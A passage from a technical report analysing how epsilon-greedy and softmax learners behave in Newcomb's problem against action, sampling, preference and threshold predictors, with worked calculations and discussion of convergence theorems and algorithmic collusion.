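It also matters whether the agent evaluates actions or policies. Neal cites a 2013 version from Scott Aaronson in which the chooser settles on a probability p of one-boxing and the predictor fills the box with the same probability. Evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory recommends p = 0. The predictor is the same as in the argument for agreement, but in that argument p is already known and the agent only compares actions given p. In Aaronson's version the evidential agent chooses p, and a high p is good evidence of a full box.

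### Why a learner may not settle

A learner's averages approximate the values calculated by an agent that knows its own policy only if the learner's policy stayed the same while it collected its data. Suppose an agent played the first half of its rounds at p = 0.95 and the second half at p = 0.05. It mostly one-boxed in the first half, when the box was usually full, and mostly two-boxed in the second, when the box was usually empty. Overall, the box was full in 90.5% of one-boxing rounds and 9.5% of two-boxing rounds. Its averages therefore put one-boxing at $905,000 and two-boxing at $96,000, even though two-boxing was worth $1,000 more throughout (own calculation). Neal's two groups of choosers, which had different probabilities of one-boxing, produced the same kind of misleading correlation.

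Much smaller changes in p are enough to make one-boxing look better. For plain averages over a long record, the difference between the two shares is the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. One-boxing looks better when the difference exceeds K/M. At the classic stakes and an average p of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.016 in p is enough (own calculation).

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy converges, so it identifies where an agent can settle but doesn't show that it will. Theorem 3 doesn't show that the policy will converge either. Bell and colleagues point out that a learner need not converge to a ratifiable policy even when one exists, and they prove that some learners never converge.

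An ε-greedy agent has particular trouble settling because its policy jumps whenever its preference changes. Suppose the agent with ε = 0.01 has made its 9,900 exploratory tries and Q(two-box) now leads Q(one-box) by $1,000. The agent switches to two-boxing, p drops from 0.99 to 0.01, and the box is now almost always empty. Each $1,000 payout lowers Q(two-box) by about $100, while Q(one-box) hardly moves. After about ten rounds the lead is gone, and the agent returns to one-boxing (own calculation).

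## When the predictor forecasts only the agent's preferred action

A preference predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent's current estimates favour one-boxing, even in rounds when the agent explores. An agent that prefers one-boxing therefore gets the million as well as the smaller sum every time it two-boxes at random, so two-boxing looks better to it. The claim that exploring agents learn to two-box seems to fit this predictor best, but whether the claim holds depends on what the agent does with its old data after it switches to two-boxing.

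### Demski's argument

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the claim in *Predictable Exploration* and, with Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency*. The argument starts with why an agent needs to explore. An agent that can predict its own next action has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. A little uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't solve this. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would do so only when malfunctioning. If that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is flawed.

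Exploration gives the agent experience of going right while its circuits work. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent explore by taking a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. But an action that the agent can't predict may also surprise everyone else, so its results may differ from those of taking the same action routinely.

In one example, an applicant for a security job lives in a world where everyone explores at random. The interviewer is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. They want someone with too much integrity to steal, even if that person thought they could get away with it. The applicant might still gain from an exploratory theft, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But the applicant would not gain from a habit of stealing, because the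 interviewer would recognise them as unreliable.

Getting the job corresponds to a full opaque box, and stealing corresponds to two-boxing. An applicant that judges theft by its exploratory thefts will conclude that stealing is profitable and start to steal regularly. The argument is convincing up to this point, but the example leaves out what happens next. An applicant that steals regularly will stop getting hired, and it will learn from that as well.

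### The four rewards

Against a preference predictor, the reward depends on the action and on the agent's preference at the time:

| | Agent prefers one-boxing (box full) | Agent prefers two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

These are the payouts of the original problem, but the columns now stand for the agent's own preference. Within each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The agent sees the $1,001,000 in the left column and the $0 in the right column only when it explores. It never sees both columns at once, so it can't observe directly that preferring one-boxing is worth nearly a million dollars a round.

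At ε = 0.01, this predictor is right in 99% of rounds. But all its errors occur in exploratory rounds, so two-boxing looks better by K whichever action the agent prefers (own calculation).

The philosopher Isaac Levi warned in 1975 that a predictor can be highly accurate overall without being highly accurate for each choice, if one choice is much more common than the other. He concluded that the problem has no determinate answer. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both choices, because that measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. This requirement rules out the preference predictor, but someone who checked only its overall record would see 99% accuracy and might well expect a learner to one-box.

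### When the predictor foresees some exploration

Suppose the predictor foresees a share c of the agent's exploratory actions, perhaps because it can sometimes reconstruct the agent's random numbers. While the agent prefers one-boxing, the box is empty in a share c of its exploratory two-boxing rounds. The action values are then

Q(one-box) = M

Q(two-box) = (1 − c)M + K

While the agent prefers two-boxing, the box is full in a share c of its exploratory one-boxing rounds, and the values are

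Q(one-box) = cM

Q(two-box) = K

One-boxing has the higher value in both cases when c > K/M (own calculation). An agent with accurate estimates will then learn to one-box, whichever action it preferred at first.

At the classic stakes, one-boxing becomes the better action once the predictor foresees slightly more than one exploratory action in a thousand. At ε = 0.01, this would raise its overall accuracy from 99% to just over 99.001%. With the smaller prizes that Bell and colleagues use, M = 10 and K = 5, the predictor would have to foresee more than half of the exploratory actions, which would put its overall accuracy above 99.5% (own calculation). So the claim that the agent learns to two-box is fragile at the classic stakes but much more robust when the prizes are closer together.

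The agent needs a lot of data to notice a small c. When the agent prefers one-boxing and c = 0.01, one-boxing is worth $9,000 more than two-boxing. But 99 out of 100 exploratory rounds pay $1,001,000, and the remaining one pays $1,000. The agent would need about 490 exploratory rounds, or 49,000 rounds in total at ε = 0.01, before the difference was twice its standard error (own calculation).

### What happens after the agent switches

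When c = 0, the predictor foresees no exploration. One kind of agent discards its records whenever its preference changes and tries both actions again before it reconsiders. At ε = 0.01, such an agent that prefers one-boxing will two-box at random after about 100 rounds. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and switches to two-boxing. About 100 rounds later it one-boxes at random, compares $0 with $1,000, and keeps its preference. One try of each action is enough because the payouts don't vary while the preference stays the same. Every later comparison gives the same result, so the agent two-boxes from then on, apart from exploration. Its earnings drop from about $1 million a round to about $990 (own calculation).

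This agent does what Demski's argument suggests. Demski was writing about agents that use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Such an agent might be able to tell that its past payouts came from a time when it had a different preference, and so behave like the agent that starts afresh. An ordinary ε-greedy learner can't do this because it stores one number for each action and keeps that number when its preference changes.

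Suppose an agent with a constant learning rate of α = 0.1 has long preferred one-boxing, so Q(one-box) is $1,000,000. Each exploratory two-boxing round moves Q(two-box) a tenth of the way towards $1,001,000. Eventually Q(two-box) passes Q(one-box), and the agent comes to prefer two-boxing. The predictor forecasts this and leaves the opaque box empty. In the next round the agent two-boxes deliberately and gets $1,000, so Q(two-box) falls to about $900,000. Q(one-box) is still $1,000,000 because the agent has not one-boxed since, so the agent immediately prefers one-boxing again.

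The process then repeats, with these estimates (own calculation):

| | Q(one-box) | Q(two-box) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the preference changes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,022 | Two-boxing |
| After one deliberate two-boxing round | $1,000,000 | $900,120 | One-boxing |
| After 43 more exploratory tries | $1,000,000 | $999,913 | One-boxing |
| After 44 more exploratory tries | $1,000,000 | $1,000,022 | Two-boxing |

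It takes 44 exploratory tries of two-boxing to offset one deliberate try. At ε = 0.01, the agent therefore prefers one-boxing for about 4,400 rounds for each round in which it prefers two-boxing. Demski is right that the agent will switch to two-boxing, but it switches back after one deliberate try.

The agent returns to one-boxing because its estimate for one-boxing is out of date. If it kept preferring two-boxing for long enough, it would learn from exploratory one-boxing rounds that the box was now empty in those rounds too. But Q(one-box) falls only in these rare rounds, while Q(two-box) falls in almost every round in which the agent prefers two-boxing. After about one in a hundred switches to two-boxing, the agent explores in the next round by one-boxing and finds nothing, so Q(one-box) drops to $900,000. It still returns to one-boxing after two deliberate two-boxing rounds, unless it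 explores again in between (own calculation).

The learning rate affects how often the agent switches to two-boxing. With α = 0.01, a deliberate two-boxing round lowers Q(two-box) by only about $10,000, but each exploratory try also recovers a smaller share of that drop, so the agent needs about 240 tries before it switches again. With the prizes of 10 and 5 and α = 0.1, a single exploratory try is enough, and the agent switches about once every hundred rounds but still prefers one-boxing about 99% of the time (own calculation).

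### An agent that starts out two-boxing

An agent that prefers two-boxing from the start behaves differently. Suppose both estimates begin at zero and the agent breaks the tie in favour of two-boxing. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 and Q(two-box) becomes positive. Whenever the agent one-boxes at random, it gets nothing, so Q(one-box) stays at zero. Every exploratory round gives the same result, so more exploration never leads the agent to prefer one-boxing. Against an action predictor, one random one-boxing round was enough to change such an agent's preference.

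If the agent breaks the same tie in favour of one-boxing, it finds the million at once and ends up in the cycle above. So a detail of the agent's starting conditions can determine whether it earns about $1,000 or about $1,000,000 a round.

In principle, an agent in the one-boxing cycle could also fall into this trap. While preferring two-boxing, it would have to one-box at random often enough to push Q(one-box) below K. At α = 0.1 and the classic stakes, this takes 66 such rounds, all before Q(two-box) falls below Q(one-box), which is too unlikely to matter if the exploration rate is low. With the prizes of 10 and 5, it takes only seven rounds, so an agent that explores a lot could get trapped within a realistic number of rounds (own calculation).

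If the agent learns at a constant rate, even a very slight ability to foresee exploration would be enough to make it stop two-boxing. Suppose the predictor foresees one exploratory action in 10,000, a tenth of K/M. Two-boxing would still look better if the agent's estimates were accurate. But the first time the predictor foresees an exploratory one-boxing round, the agent receives the million, and at α = 0.1 Q(one-box) jumps to about $100,000. The agent then switches to one-boxing, and the box is full from then on. At ε = 0.01, this takes about a million rounds on average (own calculation). K/M is therefore not the threshold between learning to two-box and learning to one-box for this agent.

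### Averages over the agent's whole history

A constant learning rate gradually forgets old rewards, so it might seem that an agent with a complete record would do better at finding out which action pays more. Suppose the agent keeps plain averages of everything each action has ever paid. Let f be the share of all rounds so far in which it preferred one-boxing. Its one-boxing rounds consist of ordinary rounds from the time it preferred one-boxing, when the box was full, and exploratory rounds from the time it preferred two-boxing, when the box was empty. For its two-boxing rounds it is the other way round. The shares of full boxes are therefore

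P(full | one-box) = (1 − ε)f / [(1 − ε)f + ε(1 − f)]

P(full | two-box) = εf / [εf + (1 − ε)(1 − f)]

One-boxing has the higher average when P(full | one-box) exceeds P(full | two-box) by more than K/M. Setting the difference equal to K/M and solving gives

f(1 − f) = (K/M) × ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)(1 − (1 − 2ε)K/M)]

The left side is the same for f and 1 − f, so there are two balance points, equally far from one half. At ε = 0.01 they are (own calculation):

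| Prizes | Lower balance point | Upper balance point |
|---|---|---|
| M = $1,000,000, K = $1,000 | f = 0.001% | f = 99.999% |
| M = 10, K = 5 | f = 1% | f = 99% |

Between the two points, one-boxing has the higher average, so the agent prefers it and f rises. Above the upper point and below the lower one, two-boxing has the higher average, so the agent prefers that and f falls. The upper point is therefore stable, and the agent hovers around it. The lower point is unstable, because the agent moves away from it on either side.

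At the classic stakes, an agent that starts out one-boxing ends up preferring two-boxing in only about one round in 99,000. This ratio depends on how each two-boxing round changes the average payoff for two-boxing. A deliberate two-boxing round pays $1,000, which is $999,000 less than one-boxing has been paying. An exploratory one pays $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more. Offsetting one deliberate round therefore takes 999 exploratory rounds, which occur over about 100,000 rounds of play at ε = 0.01. With the prizes of 10 and 5, a deliberate round pays 5 less than one-boxing and an exploratory round pays 5 more, so a single exploratory round offsets a deliberate one (own calculation).

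The lower point matters only for agents that start out two-boxing or inherit a record of it. At the classic stakes, such an agent keeps preferring two-boxing only if it has found the box full in fewer than about one in a thousand of its one-boxing rounds, because a single full box outweighs hundreds of empty ones. But an agent that has preferred two-boxing since its first round has never found a full box, so it keeps that preference permanently (own calculation).

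Both balance points exist only if 1 − 2ε is greater than K/M. This requires an exploration rate below 49.95% at the classic stakes, and below 25% with the prizes of 10 and 5. Above that rate, the agent's choices are too weakly linked to its preference, so two-boxing always has the higher average payoff and the agent learns to two-box wherever it starts (own calculation).

The averages favour one-boxing because they pool rounds from two different situations. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.01 has played a million rounds and preferred one-boxing in 99% of them. Its record would look like this (own calculation):

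| | One-boxing rounds | Average payout | Two-boxing rounds | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While preferring one-boxing | 980,100 | $1,000,000 | 9,900 | $1,001,000 |
| While preferring two-boxing | 100 | $0 | 9,900 | $1,000 |
| All rounds | 980,200 | $999,898 | 19,800 | $501,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each of the first two rows, yet its overall average is only about half as high. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because the box was full in almost all the one-boxing rounds but only half the two-boxing rounds. The agent doesn't record what it preferred in each round, so it can't separate the rows. Its estimates of what two-boxing would pay right now are wrong, but the error happens to keep the agent close to the policy that earns far more.

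### What the convergence theorems allow

Bell and colleagues prove that a learner with accurate estimates can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which here means two-boxing. The results above are consistent with this theorem, because it applies only if the policy converges, and the one-boxing agents keep switching. For agents that may never settle on a policy, they prove three further theorems about the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action. These theorems assume that exploration fades to zero and that the shares approach a limit.

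The theorems' rewards usually vary continuously with the policy, whereas a preference predictor's forecast changes abruptly when the agent's preference does. This makes little difference here because, as exploration fades, an ε-greedy agent one-boxes with probability close to 1 or close to 0, and the preference predictor's forecast is constant near either extreme. A sampling predictor would also fill the box almost always in the first case and almost never in the second, so the theorems have the same consequences for both predictors.

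By Theorem 7, if the agent keeps taking each of several actions in a positive share of rounds, always taking any one of them must be as good as always taking any other. Always one-boxing pays M and always two-boxing pays K, so one of the two actions must have a limiting share of 100%.

Theorem 8 covers agents that keep taking several actions, each in a positive share of rounds. For each of these actions, some other action must look at least as good when the agent explores it. Otherwise the agent would eventually settle on one action permanently. Theorem 7 already rules out such a mixture in Newcomb's problem, so Theorem 8 adds no restriction there.

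Theorem 9 is the one that bears on the one-boxing cycle. It concerns an action that the agent takes infinitely often but in a vanishing share of rounds, when nearly all the exploration of that action happens while the agent is following its usual policy. At least one of two things must then be true:

- The action looks no better than the usual action under at least one of the agent's usual policies.
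- The action pays less than the usual action if the agent takes it all the time.

The theorems allow either one-boxing or two-boxing to have a limiting share of 100% (own calculation). If one-boxing has that share, two-boxing pays M + K when the agent explores it, compared with M for one-boxing. But two-boxing would pay only K if the agent always took it, so the second condition holds. If two-boxing has that share, one-boxing pays nothing when the agent explores it, so the first condition holds.

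The share of one-boxing can approach 100% without the agent's policy converging. This happens, for example, if the agent keeps plain averages and explores with probability 1/√t in round t. Once it prefers one-boxing, it makes about 20,000 exploratory tries in its first hundred million rounds. It needs 999 of these tries for each deliberate two-boxing round, so it two-boxes deliberately only about 20 times. Its policy never converges to one-boxing because it will always switch to two-boxing again at some point, but the share of these rounds shrinks towards zero (own calculation).

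So even when exploration never stops, the theorems imply only that the agent can't settle on one-boxing, not that it ends up two-boxing. The interruptions to one-boxing can each last a single round and become ever rarer.

### Cycling in other games

Bell and colleagues found persistent switching in several other problems. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy agent that never stops exploring can't converge to any policy, because it always favours one city and the only ratifiable policy is an even split. Softmax agents can mix actions more smoothly but can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. When a softmax agent gets close to that mixture, the rewards it receives move its policy away. Their Theorem 6 shows that under certain conditions on learning and exploration,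 the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues tested for cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, so the agent does best when it tries paper. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors does best, and so on. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 estimated the value of each action as the plain average of its past rewards. It moved from one preferred action to the next in every run, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Five runs with a softmax agent also showed no sign of convergence. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of agent can converge in this game, but they have not proved it.

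Rock-paper-scissors allows long phases of each action because always playing the same action leads to draws, whichever action it is, so all three are equally good in the sense of Theorem 7. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is far worse than always one-boxing, so each phase of two-boxing ends almost immediately. The experiments therefore support the general point that value learners can keep switching, but they don't show how a learner would divide its time against a preference predictor.

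There seems to be no published simulation of an ε-greedy learner playing Newcomb's problem against a preference predictor. The agent that Aryal and colleagues simulated had nothing to learn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a closer test, in which an agent plays each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always raises the current reward and lowers the next one. A learner meant to maximize only the current reward should consistently defect, but some learning algorithms cooperated. The past self resembles a predictor that always forecasts the agent's last action. Unlike a preference predictor, it would respond to an exploratory action in the next round.

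The closest published result comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies pairs of learning algorithms playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, including ε-greedy learners with a constant learning rate. The pair can cooperate most of the time despite the incentive to defect. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and gets a higher payoff. One of them starts to defect as its usual action, the other soon does the same, and the payoff for defecting falls sharply. Neither has cooperated much since, so their estimates of the payoff for cooperating are still high from when both cooperated. Both go back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

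This is the same mechanism as in Newcomb's problem with a preference predictor, including the out-of-date estimate that brings the agent back. The main difference is that the other player also has to learn to defect, whereas a preference predictor responds at once. Banchio and Mantegazza prove results about a continuous-time approximation of the learners' behaviour, which give the calculations above some independent support but don't confirm the exact figures.

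They also find that the cycle depends on the agent updating its estimate for a rarely taken action much more slowly than its estimate for a common one. Algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could equalise the speeds by dividing its learning rate by the probability of the action it took, so that rare actions get proportionally larger updates. The difference Q(two-box) − Q(one-box) then moves towards K on average, whichever action the agent prefers. If the updates are small enough, the agent settles on two-boxing (own calculation).

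Banchio and Mantegazza report that modelling the payoffs that other actions would have given also removes the effect. A similar assumption underlies *fictitious play*, a standard model of learning in games. In this model, each player works out which action would do best against the opponent's past moves. Bell and colleagues note that fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium and always converges in generic games with two players and two actions each.

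A Newcomb learner that knew about the transparent box could do something similar. After each round, it could work out what the other action would have paid and update both estimates. This would build the dominance argument into its updates, because two-boxing would always pay K more. At α = 0.1, an agent that starts with Q(one-box) at $1,000,000 and Q(two-box) at zero would prefer two-boxing after 66 rounds and never switch back (own calculation). It would then earn about $1,000 a round, while the learner that only averages its own payouts would keep earning close to $1 million.

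## When the predictor responds to the exploration rate

In 1969, Nozick introduced the rule that the opaque box is empty for a chooser who will "consciously" randomise, such as by flipping a coin, or by taking one action if the next object in sight is blue and the other if it isn't. His 1974 restatement for Gardner's column omits "consciously" and covers any choice based on a random event.

An ε-greedy agent closely resembles the second example. In every round it draws a random number and takes one action if the number is below ε and the other action if it isn't. The odds are lopsided, but Nozick's rule sets no condition on the odds. One could argue that the 1969 wording exempts a program because it doesn't randomise consciously, but the 1974 wording doesn't allow that argument.

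If the rule applies to an agent that never stops exploring, one-boxing always pays nothing and two-boxing always pays $1,000, so the agent learns to two-box. This is the better habit for as long as the agent has to explore. Exploration doesn't mislead the agent about its options, because this predictor, unlike the preference predictor, never pays an exploring agent $1,001,000 for two-boxing.

Reducing exploration doesn't help unless it reaches zero. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999999 gets an empty box every time, while one that always one-boxes gets $1 million. This jump in payoff also breaks the accuracy condition in the convergence theorem of Bell and colleagues. If an agent's probability of one-boxing approached 1 without reaching it, its estimate for one-boxing would stay at zero, while the true value under the limiting policy would be $1 million (own calculation).

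The rule could also apply round by round, so that the predictor empties the box only when it foresees that the agent's random draw will lead to exploration. An agent that prefers one-boxing then keeps its preference, because it gets $1,000,000 in ordinary rounds and $1,000 when it two-boxes at random. An agent that prefers two-boxing also keeps its preference, because it gets nothing when it one-boxes at random (own calculation).

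Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference page, objects that the clause violates "algorithm-independence", roughly the idea that payouts should depend on what an agent chooses and not on how it chooses. The page suggests using a predictor that can foresee coin flips instead. This is an action predictor, so an exploring agent learns to one-box against it. The agent learns to two-box under the clause, although the two versions of the problem differ only in how they treat coin flips.

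### A predictor that tolerates some exploration

Nozick's rule describes the strictest threshold predictor. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box whenever p, the probability of one-boxing, is at least 0.95. An ε-greedy agent reaches that level only if it prefers one-boxing and explores at a rate of 0.05 or less.

If ε is above 0.05, the predictor leaves the box empty whatever the agent prefers. At ε = 0.06, an agent that prefers two-boxing earns $940 per round on average, and one that prefers one-boxing earns $60. If ε is 0.05 or lower, the predictor fills the box whenever the agent prefers one-boxing, as a preference predictor would. At ε = 0.05, an agent that prefers one-boxing earns $1,000,050 per round on average, and one that prefers two-boxing earns $950 (own calculation).

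The extra $50 comes from the exploratory rounds, in which the agent also takes the transparent box. The best policy against this predictor is therefore to one-box with probability 0.95. If the predictor required *more than* 0.95, there would be no best policy. One-boxing with probability 0.951 would beat 0.96, 0.9501 would beat 0.951, and so on, but at 0.95 the opaque box would be empty (own calculation). Bell and colleagues point out that an optimal policy may not exist when rewards jump as the policy changes.

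Always two-boxing is still a strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem with a threshold, but Death in Damascus can lose its only strongly ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent is at least 50% likely to be there, and otherwise to Aleppo. Death's destination is then certain for any policy, and the other city is strictly better, so no policy takes only the best actions (own calculation).

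Estimating p from a sample would smooth out the jump. Suppose the predictor draws 100 actions from the agent's policy and fills the box if at least 95 are one-boxing. If the agent prefers one-boxing, the predictor then fills the box about 6% of the time at ε = 0.1, 62% at ε = 0.05 and over 99.9% at ε = 0.01. With a sample of one, this procedure is the sampling predictor, and with a very large sample it is practically a sharp threshold. Two-boxing pays exactly K more at every sample size, because the draws don't depend on the agent's actual choice (own calculation).

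### Lock-in as exploration falls

Many learners explore a lot at first and less later. One example is an agent that starts with an exploration rate of ε = 0.5 and halves it every 1,000 rounds. Both estimates start at zero, the learning rate is α = 0.1, and the threshold is 0.95. The following figures were calculated for this report.

1. In the first rounds the agent chooses at random and the box is always empty. As soon as it two-boxes, Q(two-box) rises to $100, while Q(one-box) stays at zero. It now prefers two-boxing.
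2. Over the next few thousand rounds it explores about 650 times. Each exploratory one-boxing round pays nothing, and Q(two-box) settles at $1,000. Both estimates are accurate.
3. After about 3,320 rounds, ε falls to 0.05. If the agent preferred one-boxing, the predictor would now fill the box. But the agent prefers two-boxing, so its probability of one-boxing is 0.05 and the box stays empty.
4. It explores about 72 more times in all the rounds that follow. It finds the box empty each time and goes on earning about $1,000 per round.

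The outcome would be the same if the agent never stopped exploring. It learned to two-box when that was correct, and it can observe nothing afterwards that would show the situation has changed. The predictor would fill the box only if the agent already preferred one-boxing, and the agent would come to prefer one-boxing only after finding the box full.

An agent that starts at ε = 0.05 and breaks the initial tie in favour of one-boxing gets $1 million in its first ordinary round. From then on it behaves as it would against a preference predictor, with occasional brief switches to two-boxing, and earns close to $1 million per round. If it breaks the tie in favour of two-boxing, it stays at about $1,000 per round, like the agent whose exploration rate started too high.

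On the schedule above, an optimistic starting estimate for one-boxing does not stop the agent from switching to two-boxing. Suppose Q(one-box) starts at $1,000,000 and Q(two-box) at zero, so the agent initially prefers one-boxing. While ε is above 0.05, the agent finds an empty box each time it one-boxes, and Q(one-box) falls by a tenth. After 66 such rounds, Q(one-box) is below $1,000 and the agent switches to two-boxing. This happens within about 130 rounds, when ε is still above 0.45.

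If the same agent halves its exploration rate every 20 rounds instead, ε reaches 0.05 after about 66 rounds. By then the agent has one-boxed about 53 times, and Q(one-box) has fallen to about $3,800, still above Q(two-box). The predictor starts to fill the box, and Q(one-box) climbs back towards $1 million. With the slower schedule, the agent loses about $999,000 per round because it has time to learn accurately that one-boxing pays nothing.

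A temporary increase in exploration can also lower an agent's payouts permanently. Suppose an agent has long preferred one-boxing at ε = 0.05, so both its estimates are near $1 million, and someone raises ε to 0.06. The predictor now always leaves the box empty, and each payout lowers the estimate for the action taken. After roughly 150 rounds, Q(one-box) is below $1,000. Returning ε to 0.05 then doesn't refill the box, because the agent now prefers two-boxing.

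### When the mixture itself determines the reward

With a threshold predictor, the exploration rate matters only because it can fall on the wrong side of a line. Bell and colleagues' example of an optimal policy that isn't even weakly ratifiable has no line. The rewards depend smoothly on p, which here is the probability of taking the first of two actions:

R(first) = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

R(second) = −100(p − 1/2)²

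The average reward is therefore

V(p) = p − 100(p − 1/2)²

Its slope is 1 − 200(p − 1/2), which is zero at p = 101/200, or 0.505. At that point the average reward is 0.505 − 0.0025 = 0.5025. Other policies do as follows (own calculation):

| p | First action | Second action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.505 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 0.5025 |
| 0.75 | −5.25 | −6.25 | −5.5 |
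| 0.95 | −19.25 | −20.25 | −19.3 |
| 1 | −24 | −25 | −24 |

An ε-greedy agent learns from this that the first action is better, which is true in every row. As its exploration fades, p rises towards 1 and its average reward falls towards −24. An agent that ignored the rewards and flipped a coin would average 0.5, almost the maximum. During the decline, an out-of-date estimate might make the ε-greedy agent prefer the second action for a while. That wouldn't help, because p would then be ε, which is as far from one half as 1 − ε.

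The best exploration rate is 0.495. A softmax agent would settle on the best policy if its temperature stayed at about 50, which is an odd setting when the two actions differ by only 1 in value. At a temperature of 1, it would take the first action 73% of the time and earn about −4.6. Lowering the temperature further would move its earnings towards −24 as well (own calculation).

Mandal and colleagues give a related example from performative reinforcement learning, in which always playing one of two actions is a stable policy, but playing the other with probability 1/4 can earn more.

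### Why action values can't set the exploration rate

With two actions, the policy value is V(p) = pQ₁(p) + (1 − p)Q₂(p), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the true action values under the policy p. If they change smoothly, a small increase in p changes the policy value at the rate

V′(p) = [Q₁(p) − Q₂(p)] + [pQ₁′(p) + (1 − p)Q₂′(p)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two action values, which the agent can estimate from its own rewards. The second is how much both values shift because the environment responds to the new policy. In Bell and colleagues' example, the first bracket is always 1. At p = 0.95 the second is −90, so exploring less makes the agent much worse off. At p = 0.505 the two brackets cancel (own calculation).

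An ε-greedy learner has no estimate of the second bracket, because it doesn't record how much it was exploring when it received each reward. If its exploration rate drops from 0.05 to 0.01, its average reward per round falls by 3.72, from −19.30 to −23.02 (own calculation), whereas calculating from the gap of 1 between the actions would give a gain of 0.04. Even if the agent noticed the fall, it could only lower both estimates, because the schedule sets ε and no action value stands for "explore more".

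Comparing whole exploration schedules would supply what is missing. Suppose two learners face the 0.95 threshold and both break the initial tie in favour of one-boxing. The one that explores at a constant 0.06 ends up earning $940 per round, while the one that explores at 0.05 earns close to $1 million. For the first learner, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the same is true for the second while it prefers one-boxing (own calculation). The effect of the extra percentage point of exploration therefore shows up only in the average reward over each complete run.

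This works only if the learner starts fresh with each schedule. A learner that already prefers two-boxing earns $940 at ε = 0.06, $950 at 0.05 and $990 at 0.01 (own calculation). Trying all three in turn therefore suggests that exploration costs a few dollars and never yields the million.

Small adjustments can mislead too. Above the threshold, the policy value rises by $10 for each percentage point that p falls. An agent that followed these gains by gradually lowering p from 1 to 0.95 would gain $50, and its next step would cost it $1 million (own calculation). Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds the optimal policy under assumptions that include rewards changing smoothly with the policy, so their guarantee doesn't cover a sharp threshold.

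The comparison also has to include mixed policies. In the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*, Demski notes that an agent that explores single actions predictably learns only what happens when it reliably takes each one. It could discover the million behind the 0.95 threshold this way. In Bell and colleagues' example, it would learn that one action earns −24 and the other −25, but not that mixing them almost evenly earns 0.5025.

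## What exploration costs a one-boxing policy

If an agent prefers one-boxing and explores at ε = 0.1, it two-boxes in a tenth of its rounds. Its estimate for one-boxing excludes those rounds, so it doesn't measure what the whole policy earns. The policy value V does, because it includes every round.

There is a quicker way to calculate V than averaging the two action values. The agent takes the opaque box whatever it does, so it collects M whenever that box is full, and it collects K whenever it two-boxes. Therefore

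V = M × P(full) + K × P(two-box)

where P(full) is the share of all rounds in which the opaque box is full. While the agent prefers one-boxing, P(two-box) is ε, and only P(full) depends on the predictor:

- An error-free action predictor fills the box in exactly the rounds in which the agent one-boxes. P(full) is 1 − ε, so V = M − ε(M − K).
- A sampling predictor fills the box with probability p, which is also 1 − ε, so V is again M − ε(M − K).
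- A preference predictor always fills the box, so V = M + εK.
- A threshold predictor with its level at 0.95 always fills the box if ε is at most 0.05, which gives M + εK. If ε is higher, the box is always empty and V = εK.

If the agent prefers two-boxing instead, V is K + ε(M − K) with the action and sampling predictors and (1 − ε)K with the other two. At ε = 0.1 the values are as follows (own calculation):

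| Predictor | Preferred action | Q(one-box) | Q(two-box) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Action | Two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Sampling | One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| Sampling | Two-boxing | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| Preference | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,100 |
| Preference | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $900 |
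| Threshold (0.95) | One-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Threshold (0.95) | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $900 |

At ε = 0.01 they are (own calculation):

| Predictor | Preferred action | Q(one-box) | Q(two-box) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Action | Two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Sampling | One-boxing | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
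| Sampling | Two-boxing | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |
| Preference | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,010 |
| Preference | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $990 |
| Threshold (0.95) | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,010 |
| Threshold (0.95) | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $990 |

### The same earnings, opposite rankings

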